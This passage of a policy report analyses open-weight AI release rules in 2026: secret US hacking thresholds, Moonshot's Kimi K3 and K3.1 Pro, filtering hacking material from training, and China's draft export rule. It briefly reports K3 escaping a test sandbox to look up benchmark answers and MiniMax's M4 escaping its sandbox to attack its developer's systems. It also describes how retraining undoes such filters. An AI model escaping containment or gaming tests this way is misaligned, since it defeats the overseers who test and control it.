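| Order of 2 June | President's general authority | Hacking benchmark, classified | Framework reportedly finished in August but not published |
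| Export controls of 12 June | Export control law | None given | Lifted on 30 June |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | None, a request | None given | Public launch on 9 July |
| Accord of 29 September | None, a voluntary pledge | None in the reported terms | Six companies signed |

The best argument for deciding case by case is that models change faster than rules. Some standard hacking tests were already too easy for Mythos Preview when it appeared, so a threshold based on them would have been out of date. Officials can also consider factors that a test score omits, such as a newly discovered jailbreak or a partner's links to a foreign government, and can reverse their decisions quickly. A Commerce Department spokesman cited the two weeks between the export controls and the partial release of Mythos 5 as evidence of diligence.

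Secrecy has a reasonable defence too. Publishing the test tasks would spoil them, as it would CAISI's PortBench, and might also give attackers ideas.

That defence justifies keeping the test questions secret better than it justifies keeping the threshold secret. A government can describe in general terms what a model must not be able to do while keeping the test tasks private. OpenAI does roughly this with its Critical level. Without even a general description, a developer can't know before an expensive launch whether officials will object. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called the June decision "entirely arbitrary" in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

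Unpublished criteria also make it hard to show that a decision was about safety. The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months over military use of its models and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Perhaps officials would have treated any company the same way after Jassy's call, but neither Anthropic nor its competitors could check this without a published standard.

The ban harmed cyber defenders, among others. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than 100 technology and security executives asked the administration to lift it, arguing that it had taken the best models away from the people who repair software. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Anthropic supported giving officials the power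 to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

### What Beijing would be asked to match

If Washington asked China to stop its companies from publishing models above the American threshold, Chinese officials could not tell Moonshot or DeepSeek what that threshold was, because the NSA's level is classified. They also could not check whether Washington applied it equally to American companies. The United States could share the level privately, but an intelligence agency would be especially reluctant to give a rival a measure of offensive hacking ability. American allies have had a milder version of this problem. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on Washington's decisions about who could use Mythos and Fable.

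The legal positions would also be uneven, because the June order rejects compulsory licensing for American developers. Beijing could cite 12 June as evidence that the United States restricts models when it wants to, using whatever law is available.

Chinese officials could try to infer a US rule from what the US government did in June. It let the general public use a model of Mythos 5's ability only behind strong safeguards, and kept the less protected version for approved institutions. Nobody can guarantee that safeguards will stay on a downloaded model, so by the same reasoning a developer should not publish weights at the level of Mythos 5. That would have ruled out publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. But the US government has never stated such a rule, and Chinese officials could fairly ask why Moonshot should follow it before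 the United States has put it in writing for Amazon and OpenAI.

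## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and the removal of cyberattack material from training

Moonshot published two very large open-weight models in the second half of 2026. The first, Kimi K3, set off a dispute in Washington over whether Chinese companies were copying American models. Moonshot removed security material from the training of the second, K3.1 Pro, to try to make it worse at hacking, and reported how much difference this made.

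### Kimi K3

K3 launched on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, it was the first open model of nearly that size. K3 consists largely of 896 components called experts and uses only 16 of them at a time. This reduces the computation needed, but whoever runs K3 still has to store all the weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is far too much for a home computer, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent the machines.

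Moonshot acknowledged in its launch post that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but said it beat the other models Moonshot had tested. Within a day, K3 replaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for coding the visible parts of websites, according to The Wire China. Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) described the launch, which came a month after the US government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as a challenge to the assumption that Chinese developers trail by months. That assumption held up better in hacking, where the joint British and American test a week later found K3 far behind the best closed models.

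Moonshot released the full weights as promised, but under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Such a licence won't stop someone already planning a crime, though it can influence companies worried about lawsuits.

In August, K3 escaped from a test sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). K3's weights were already public, so Moonshot could not correct every copy.

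### The distillation dispute

Five days after the launch, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese AI developers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). The next day Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. The Commerce Department was also investigating whether Chinese firms had illegal access to advanced chips.

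Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to train K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible. The public had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total before K3's launch, during a few days in June and the first half of July. That is very little time to build a model of K3's size. But a developer can add another model's outputs late in training, so the dates don't settle whether K3 was trained on Fable 5's outputs.

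The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the hacking results as support for the accusation. K3 was close to the frontier in coding but weak at cyberattacks. A model trained on Fable 5's answers might well show this pattern, because Fable 5's safeguards block many hacking requests and leave few such answers to copy. A simpler explanation is that K3 may have had too little training after the initial stage. Moonshot later found that its models' hacking ability rose as it gave them more of this training.

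MOFCOM replied on 27 July by accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatening countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). Several US agencies then issued a joint advisory, and the ministry responded to it with a longer reply on 9 September, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The ministry called the accusations groundless, defended distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said some American companies had distilled Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) adds that China was still willing to discuss AI risks with the United States.

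In July the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" the AI dialogue and the September summit, but both went ahead.

The Americans were also divided. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied Washington against cheaper Chinese models. By then, these models accounted for about 60% of the tokens that US companies used through OpenRouter, a service offering many developers' models. David Sacks, whose objections had reportedly helped to delay the June executive order, wrote in reply that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that the leading American labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

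Sanctions over distillation would be a poor way to limit dangerous releases because they depend on how a company built its model, not on what the model can do. They would cover a harmless distilled model but miss a dangerous one trained without distillation. They also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that an American proposal for a safety limit is really meant to protect American sales.

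Distillation matters for safety in one respect. If open developers rely on it heavily, the public launch of a stronger closed model also helps the next open model catch up, which leaves governments less time to prepare.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and offered it at once through its apps and API. The weights became public on 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%).

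Developers train a large model in stages. Pre-training uses an enormous range of text. Mid-training uses a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, often with a lot of computer code. The last stage is reinforcement learning on practice tasks.

Developers can filter at any of these stages. To filter text, they typically search for telltale terms and then use a small model to check the documents in context, since a page that mentions a virus may come from a news story or a school textbook. Before training begins, they delete the documents that fail this check. In reinforcement learning, they leave out whole tasks, such as breaking into a deliberately flawed program.

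*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the mid-training text and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept the general coding tasks.

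Moonshot then used an in-house test to compare that version with one trained with the cyberattack material left in. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system that most servers use), with the normal protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It succeeds if it makes the program run code that the model has chosen within three attempts.

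| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

### How much difference the filter made

Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The removal took away 9.5 points, so the released model still gained 47.7. The share of the increase that the filter prevented was therefore

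$$\frac{90.5-81.0}{90.5-33.3}=\frac{9.5}{57.2}\approx 17\%$$

This somewhat understates the filter's effect, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. CAISI's scale avoids the problem by comparing the odds of success, and on a similar scale the filter prevented about 27% of the increase. The filter also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. On any of these measures, though, the released model is much closer to the unfiltered version than to K3.

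The difference might matter little to a real attacker. Suppose an attacker needs only one working attack and can try two flaws, each about as hard as those in Moonshot's test. If success on one is independent of success on the other, the released model produces at least one working attack 96% of the time and the unfiltered version 99%. Both figures are probably too high, because a model that fails on one flaw is more likely to fail on a similar one, but having several targets still offsets much of the filter's effect.

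Only Moonshot has made this comparison, and outsiders cannot repeat it because the unfiltered version is not public. Moonshot would presumably have preferred to report a larger effect, which makes the modest figure easier to believe. The released model's high score has some outside support, since AISI found the model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks.

### The biology experiment

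Filtering has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. Some models were trained on unfiltered text. For others, the researchers first removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They flagged documents with a list of terms, then used a small language model to choose which to drop. The filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

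The researchers tested the models on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, excluding those a model could answer from clues in the wording. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered ones, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

To simulate an attack, they then retrained the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, while safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few dozen steps.

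Even 10,000 steps is a limited amount of retraining. It covers 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and a well-funded group could collect more text and train for longer. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards. K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and a model that size may be able to infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology that remains in its training data.

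Filtering failed when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the prompt, because the models could still understand and use it. A model with a search tool could find such material by itself. The researchers also tried a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up. It helped, but an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents could still get past both safeguards.

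This result is still valuable to a government worried about novices, who may not know which documents to look for or how to tell a good one from a bad one. A filtered model is less able to help them with either.

### Why hacking is harder to separate

Dangerous biology depends largely on particular facts and procedures that appear in a small part of the scientific literature. A developer can remove that part from the training data and still have a model that tutors biology competently.

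Hacking depends more on skills that any good programmer needs. To find a flaw, a model reads code and notices where the programmer assumed something that isn't always true, as it would when fixing an ordinary bug. To exploit the flaw, it writes a small program, watches it fail and tries again. OpenAI's earlier test of gpt-oss also suggested that hacking relies on general skill, since extra practice on hacking puzzles barely helped.

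Useful security lessons also appear in text that nobody would label as security. For example, a programmer might write "check the length before copying" in a routine update. A model trained on that note learns how to write safe code and what to look for in unsafe code. Published fixes, like the ones GLM-5.3 used to attack Firefox, are another example. No filter could remove all such material without removing much of the data that makes a coding model useful.

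Moonshot's figures fit this explanation, since the model gained nearly 48 points even though the security material had been removed from both later stages. Maier concludes that offensive ability emerges from general training data. That is probably right, but the filter may also have missed relevant documents and tasks. Moonshot has not published its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much the general data and the missed material each contributed. Ability that comes from general data would be harder to remove, because a better filter would not help.

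K3.1 Pro is also not a full test of filtering, because Moonshot started from K3, which had already learned whatever its own pre-training contained, and filtered only what came afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. A developer that did the same with hacking material might get an effect larger than 9.5 points. But to find out, it would have to train a new model of nearly three trillion weights, which might be worse at programming and sell badly.

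Moonshot's comparison covers only the model as released, so it is also unclear how much retraining would undo the reduction. A group with enough computing power could put security tasks back into the reinforcement learning, roughly as in Moonshot's unfiltered version. An attacker would only have to recover the 9.5-point difference, and could do a lot of damage even without it.

### Filtering as a substitute for a threshold

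Filtering makes a model less capable than it would otherwise have been, but does not keep it below a release threshold if the model is improving quickly. Filtering reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability somewhat, but the model was still more than twice as successful as K3 on Moonshot's test.

Moonshot also stated a principle for release. According to Maier, the company does not want open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This threshold is relative to closed models, so the permitted level of capability rises whenever they improve.

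The filter lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, from above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's to below it. Under a rule that no new open model may be better at hacking than the best existing one, Moonshot could have published only the filtered version. Under an absolute limit of, say, 50% on the same test, both versions would have failed, as would DeepSeek's model. The rule based on existing models would therefore have let Moonshot publish only because DeepSeek had already released a model that was better at hacking.

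Filtering is therefore more useful for meeting a threshold than for replacing one. A developer whose model is slightly over the limit could filter the training data, retrain and test again, and would have a commercial reason to improve its filtering. Removal seems to work well for biological weapons, so this might be enough there to let a company publish an otherwise very capable model. A company whose model is far over the limit for hacking would probably have to withhold the weights.

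A joint agreement that only required filtering would also be hard to verify. American officials can download K3.1 Pro and measure what it can do, but they cannot see which documents Moonshot deleted. Companies treat their training data as a trade secret, and the distillation dispute has given Chinese developers even less reason to show it to Americans. A limit on test results would be easier for both governments to verify, and each company could decide how to stay under it.

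### The cost to defenders

Security teams also write attacks, because a company that learns of 500 flaws in its software can't fix them all in a day, and a working attack shows which ones are urgent. Moonshot itself argued that open models help defenders, such as those checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Hugging Face had relied on an open model after its break-in.

A partial reduction may hurt defenders more than attackers, because a defender wants to know about every serious flaw and an attacker needs only one. Out of 100 flaws like those in Moonshot's test, the released model would fail to produce an attack for 19, compared with nine or ten for the unfiltered version. A defender using the released model would have about twice as many uncertain cases, while an attacker would still have working attacks for 81 flaws. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm to defenders,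 who can repair a flaw without first writing an attack and may have access to a stronger closed model.

How much the reduction protects people depends on how much harm the full ability would do. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as open weights in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of disaster. He expected security incidents to increase faster, but not to change suddenly in kind.

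A wave of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage code. Some called it "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it. He accepted that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software. He also pointed out that a working attack is only one step towards harm. The Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 could steal files from a computer, but only if the victim visited a website the attacker had prepared.

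Lambert's argument has the advantage of using evidence from after a real release. But a month or two is a short time, and successful intruders often go unnoticed for longer. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on its new simulated networks. If matching Mythos 5 is the relevant threshold, the observation period began only on 4 November.

### MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent

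In December another Chinese developer, MiniMax, announced a different way to keep dangerous abilities out of a public release. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that during training and testing, MiniMax's M4 model, which has 2.7 trillion weights, broke modern encryption schemes that had passed expert review and had no publicly known weaknesses. It also found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code, and combined flaws to escape its sandbox and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened its defences as a result.

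MiniMax said it had restricted some capabilities in the public release and would provide them separately to a few approved research institutions in China. This resembles Anthropic's division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic could keep both on servers it controlled.

Ma does not explain how MiniMax made the division, which determines whether attackers could undo it in an open-weight model. If the company trained the public version without the dangerous material, as Moonshot did, an attacker would have to teach the model those skills. If it trained the full model first and then taught it to refuse, the skills are probably still in the weights, and someone could recover them easily. Ma also reports no before-and-after score for MiniMax like Moonshot's, so readers cannot judge from this account how much the company held back.

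Even less is known about the other companies. Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse, but Ma doesn't describe them. DeepSeek went further and published conditions for releasing its most advanced models. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Ma that the trend was toward "stricter release thresholds for frontier systems" and was not a retreat from open source. This slightly overstates what Moonshot and MiniMax have done, since both have reported reducing what a model can do but neither has named a fixed capability level at which it would refuse to publish a model.

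MiniMax's plan reduces the harm to defenders by letting approved institutions use the full abilities to find and repair flaws, but only institutions in China are eligible. Much of the open-source code that M4 examined presumably runs worldwide, and a hospital in Ohio that depends on it would have to wait for someone else to share the fix.

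## China's draft export rule for large AI models, October 2026

On 16 October 2026, a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a proposed rule that would add the largest and highest-ranked Chinese AI models to the country's list of restricted technology exports. A developer would then need a licence before publishing the weights of such a model. Moonshot and MiniMax had chosen for themselves what to leave out of their public models, but the rule would give the government a say in such releases. Officials have promised to make the licence automatic, so the rule would block very little at first, but the government would have the legal power to hold a model back.

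### Openness and control in Chinese policy

President Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. He has also repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control. These aims conflict when a developer wants to publish a model that nobody could control afterwards.

Existing Chinese policy does little to resolve the conflict. The AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version came out in September 2025, is the government's general guide to AI risks. It is advisory, so a developer could ignore its recommendations on open models without breaking the law. The technical standards committee TC260 updates it each year. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the updates as a way for the country's internet regulator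 to keep its influence while holding off on new binding rules.

China's binding rules on generative AI date from 2023 and require a company to file its model with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Companies in Beijing had completed filings for 216 models by the end of February 2026, and the city had cut the average time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press (2026). But the rules apply only to services open to the public and exclude research and development (Teng, 2023). A developer that uploads weights to a foreign website without running a public service in China could plausibly fall outside them. An export rule fits this case better because the upload itself sends the technology abroad.

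### Which models the draft covers

The official text, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (商务部, 2026), proposes 40 additions to the export list, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

News reports described the test for large models in different ways. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) summed it up with a single figure, two trillion parameters (another word for weights). The draft's annex has three criteria, and a model needs to meet only one of them. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, lists them:

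- training that used at least 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation)
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

The magazine 南风窗 reads the criteria the same way in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (南风窗, 2026), putting Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 above the size limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is under the limit, but 南风窗 counts it among the top ten. MOFCOM has not named any models.

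Other entries depend on a model's training data or its use. A company could not export a model trained on what China classes as "core data" and offered as a service. If the company had instead used the less sensitive "important data", it would need a licence, however small the model. Companies would also need a licence to export advanced agents, but the ministries would ban the export of agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026) describes a list that runs from model weights to the design of AI chips.

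Two further entries are closer to the catastrophic capabilities that worry both governments. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software flaws. These entries would clearly cover a specialised hacking tool, but it is less clear whether they would cover a general model that is good at hacking, such as GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro. If officials applied the ban on malicious code to such a model, the developer could not publish it at all, because licences are available only for restricted technology, not banned technology. The draft could then limit how capable at hacking a released model may be, though the public criteria don't specify how good at writing attacks a model would have to be for the ban to apply.

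### Registration since 16 October

The list is a proposal, but a temporary registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, a company must register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology in the draft. The requirement also covers exports already under way. Announcement No. 48 requires registration when a company transfers ownership of technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other cases by notifying companies. Each company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list.

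The main items on the form are the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. These suit a sale to one foreign buyer, but an open release has no single recipient or destination and usually no price. Test results are not among the main items, so an official reading the form might not be able to tell whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

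DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first developers publicly known to have registered. Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, reported on 22 October that both had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad (reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, 2026). On 23 October, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner.

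Registration is closer to giving notice than to seeking approval, although ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) called it an "approval". The announcement does not require a company to wait for a reply and gives no grounds for MOFCOM to refuse. Both companies finished registering within a week of the rule's publication. That suggests the process is quick for ordinary releases, but it is little evidence of how officials would treat a model that alarmed them.

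Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro while the duty was in force. The model is probably about as large as K3, which is over the size limit, so Moonshot probably had to register as well.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The announcement sets no date for the final list. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that China could finish the list before 2027 and publish guidance for companies afterwards (EconoTimes, *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft*, 2026).

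### Open release compared with other exports

Accounts of the draft also differ on how freely a company could publish a large model. 南风窗 suggests that the open versions of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt from the restrictions because their weights are already public. That is correct, but the same reasoning does not apply to new models, because the announcement exempts only technology that has already entered the public domain through open release or academic papers.

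New releases get easier treatment than most exports but are not exempt. On the day of the announcement, MOFCOM's spokesperson said that open releases of AI technology will qualify for "automatic licences and other facilitation", which should in most cases let a company export as soon as it files (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The table combines the announcement with the spokesperson's answers.

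| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment once the list is in force |
|---|---|
| Offers it to foreign users through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
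| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Has already published the weights | Outside the controls |

The exemption for online services makes sense on safety grounds, since the developer keeps control of the model. The treatment of weights is harder to defend on those grounds. Baidu would need an ordinary licence to install ERNIE 5.0 on the servers of one bank in Singapore, but it would get a licence automatically if it published the same weights for everyone, including that bank and any criminal who wanted them.

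The order makes more sense as commercial policy. A private transfer gives one foreign firm an asset that its rivals lack, while an open release wins users for Chinese technology around the world and lets Chinese firms use the model too.

The Chinese government would have to act before a company uploads a model, as with the American exemption for widely available software. It could punish a company that published without a licence, but the model would already be outside the controls.

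### Why size and computing power are weak tests of danger

Size is the easiest of the three criteria to check. Anyone with the weights can count them, and a developer chooses the number before training. Officials could therefore know months ahead that a model would need a licence.

Computing power is a little harder to check, because nobody can read the total from the finished weights. Officials would have to rely on the developer's records or estimate it. The usual estimate for a language model is

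$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Only active parameters count because many large models, including K3, use a small part of themselves at a time.

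Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The total is

$$6 \times (100 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) = 1.8 \times 10^{25}$$

This is less than a fifth of the draft's limit of 10^26. The developer would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the limit with the same design. But the model could still have more than two trillion parameters in total, in which case it would require a licence. The table compares it with two other invented models, each trained on 30 trillion tokens.

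| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training FLOP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 trillion | 100 billion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes, because of size |
| 1.9 trillion | 100 billion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Not unless it ranks in the top ten |
| 600 billion | 600 billion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes, because of computing power |

The first two models might be almost equally capable, and a developer could choose the second to avoid paperwork. Under the European Union's AI Act, models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are presumed to pose systemic risk. That lower threshold would cover all three models, but it triggers safety duties rather than a ban on release.

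The formula is also less reliable for newer models. It assumes that training consists of reading text, but in reinforcement learning the model also generates many attempts at each task. A developer and a regulator could reach different totals for the same model unless they agreed on how to count this work.

The larger problem is that neither number measures what a model can do, however it is counted. K3.1 Pro is about the same size as K3 but was more than twice as successful in Moonshot's hacking test. Extra computing power explains some of that difference, but it doesn't explain the *Deep Ignorance* results, in which filtering the training text changed what models of the same size knew about biological threats. By the formula, each of these small models used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of the draft's limit.

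A fixed compute limit also becomes looser as developers learn to train more efficiently. If a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today needs half as much in a year, a model with the same abilities could then stay under the limit. MOFCOM says it will revise the list as technology develops, but its stated purpose is to remove technology that is no longer advanced. A safety rule might instead need to expand to cover smaller models.

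The top-ten criterion at least depends on performance, but it is relative, so a dangerous model ranked eleventh could leave China without a licence if it was under the other limits. The draft also relies on "mainstream public evaluations", which mostly measure general ability. The tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed that a model's ranking can depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

The draft has more detailed performance tests for agents. According to 南风窗, one criterion covers an agent that can break a job into at least 20 steps, planning with 80% accuracy and completing the steps with 90% success. These figures measure an agent's usefulness more than its danger, though the ability to follow a long plan also matters for cyberattacks. The draft shows that Chinese officials are willing to write measured performance into an export rule, which a limit on dangerous capabilities would also require.

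Yuyuan Tantian makes an argument that would support such a limit: testing a model's risks costs far less than training it, so many research institutes and governments could do the testing. The draft doesn't use this advantage, because its criteria for large models include no test of risk. Size and computing power would be more useful for deciding which models officials should test before release.

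The draft is clearer than the American rules in that a Chinese developer can work out from its numbers whether a model needs a licence. The level in Trump's June order is classified, so American developers cannot check their models against it.

### Safety, industry and bargaining

MOFCOM's spokesperson gave safety as the first reason for the AI entries, citing the risk that malicious-code technology could reach "non-state actors" who might use it against critical infrastructure, military systems or government networks. Bessent had described the purpose of the AI talks in almost the same words in May. The two governments therefore share at least one stated fear, which open weights make harder to address.

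This explains the entries on hacking better than it explains the rules for large models. A model can fall under those rules because it is big or highly ranked, even if it is harmless. The same list includes solar technology, which poses no risk of escaping human control, though MOFCOM cites its use in spacecraft and defence.

The desire to protect Chinese industry explains more of the draft. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who say the list should prevent the loss of core technologies. One of them, trade professor Cui Fan, complained that other countries restrict China's research while trying to "cherry-pick" its best technology.

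南风窗 traces the AI rules partly to the case of Manus, a company whose AI agent attracted wide attention in early 2025. Manus moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore that summer, and in December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments blocked the purchase, and in August Manus declared it was independent again.

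The registration rule covers every way a company could repeat what Manus tried, whether by selling its technology, licensing it or coming under foreign ownership. It fits open release much less well. This is good evidence that the drafters were thinking mainly about acquisitions and private deals.

The draft may also have helped Beijing in its talks with Washington, because a government with a licensing system can offer to relax it, or threaten to tighten it, to win concessions such as easier access to chips. The draft came out three weeks after the September summit, and the comment period ended four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. MOFCOM had threatened countermeasures over the distillation accusations as recently as September. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal as part of China's competition with the United States.

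The spokesperson called the draft routine and denied that it was aimed at any country. The timing gives the denial some support, since officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, before the dispute over K3, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Washington's existing chip controls could still have influenced them, and they could have chosen the publication date with Shenzhen in mind. But the draft is a weak threat, because American companies can keep using every Chinese model that is already public, and the promise of automatic licences covers the next ones.

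### Will Beijing restrict open weights?

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. MOFCOM led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Zhipu (Z.ai's Chinese name) took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft is much closer to the mild end of that range, but it shows that the talks led to a proposed rule.

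The draft would also make a later restriction easier. At present, if Beijing wanted to stop Moonshot from publishing a model, it would have to find a legal basis quickly, as Washington did with Fable 5. With the list in force, MOFCOM could end automatic approval for open releases or limit it to models that had passed a safety test. Companies would already be filing before each release, so officials would have advance notice.

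Chinese hospitals and banks use much of the same software as foreign ones, so a published model can be used to attack either. If a criminal group used a Chinese open model in a serious attack inside China, the economic case for openness might suddenly look less persuasive. Meinhardt and colleagues had warned that China's support for open models could reverse in this way.

The arguments on the other side are stronger for now. Open models have brought Chinese companies users and influence around the world, and Xi has personally backed open source. MOFCOM's spokesperson gave encouraging open source as the second reason for the AI entries, after safety. The ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated. China would find it awkward to try to win over poorer countries with open technology while withholding the best of it.

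Chinese officials have also tended to soften their AI rules after hearing from companies. The final version of the 2023 rules was much narrower than the draft. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law quoted by Teng, thought the change might mean that Beijing saw itself in an AI race. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions on the export list told Yuyuan Tantian that the October draft reflected many of the concerns companies had raised about an earlier version.

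China would also lose a great deal by acting alone. If it stopped its companies from publishing models above some level, American developers such as Amazon could take over their users, and the danger from open weights would remain. A matching American limit would reduce that loss, but the US government has not proposed one.

A general ban on publishing large models therefore seems unlikely in the near future. Beijing could more plausibly hold back a single model that is exceptionally good at hacking, perhaps under the entry on malicious code, and keep licensing the rest automatically. The final list's wording will matter, especially if it attaches conditions to the automatic licence or explains when a general model counts as malicious-code technology.

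## DeepSeek's conditions for withholding weights, December 2026

On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page policy summary on its website explaining when it would refuse to publish a model's weights. The policy depends on how dangerous a model is, whereas China's draft export rule sorts large models by size, computing power and ranking, without testing their danger. By the next day the summary had disappeared from the site, but users had saved copies and several news outlets had described it in detail.

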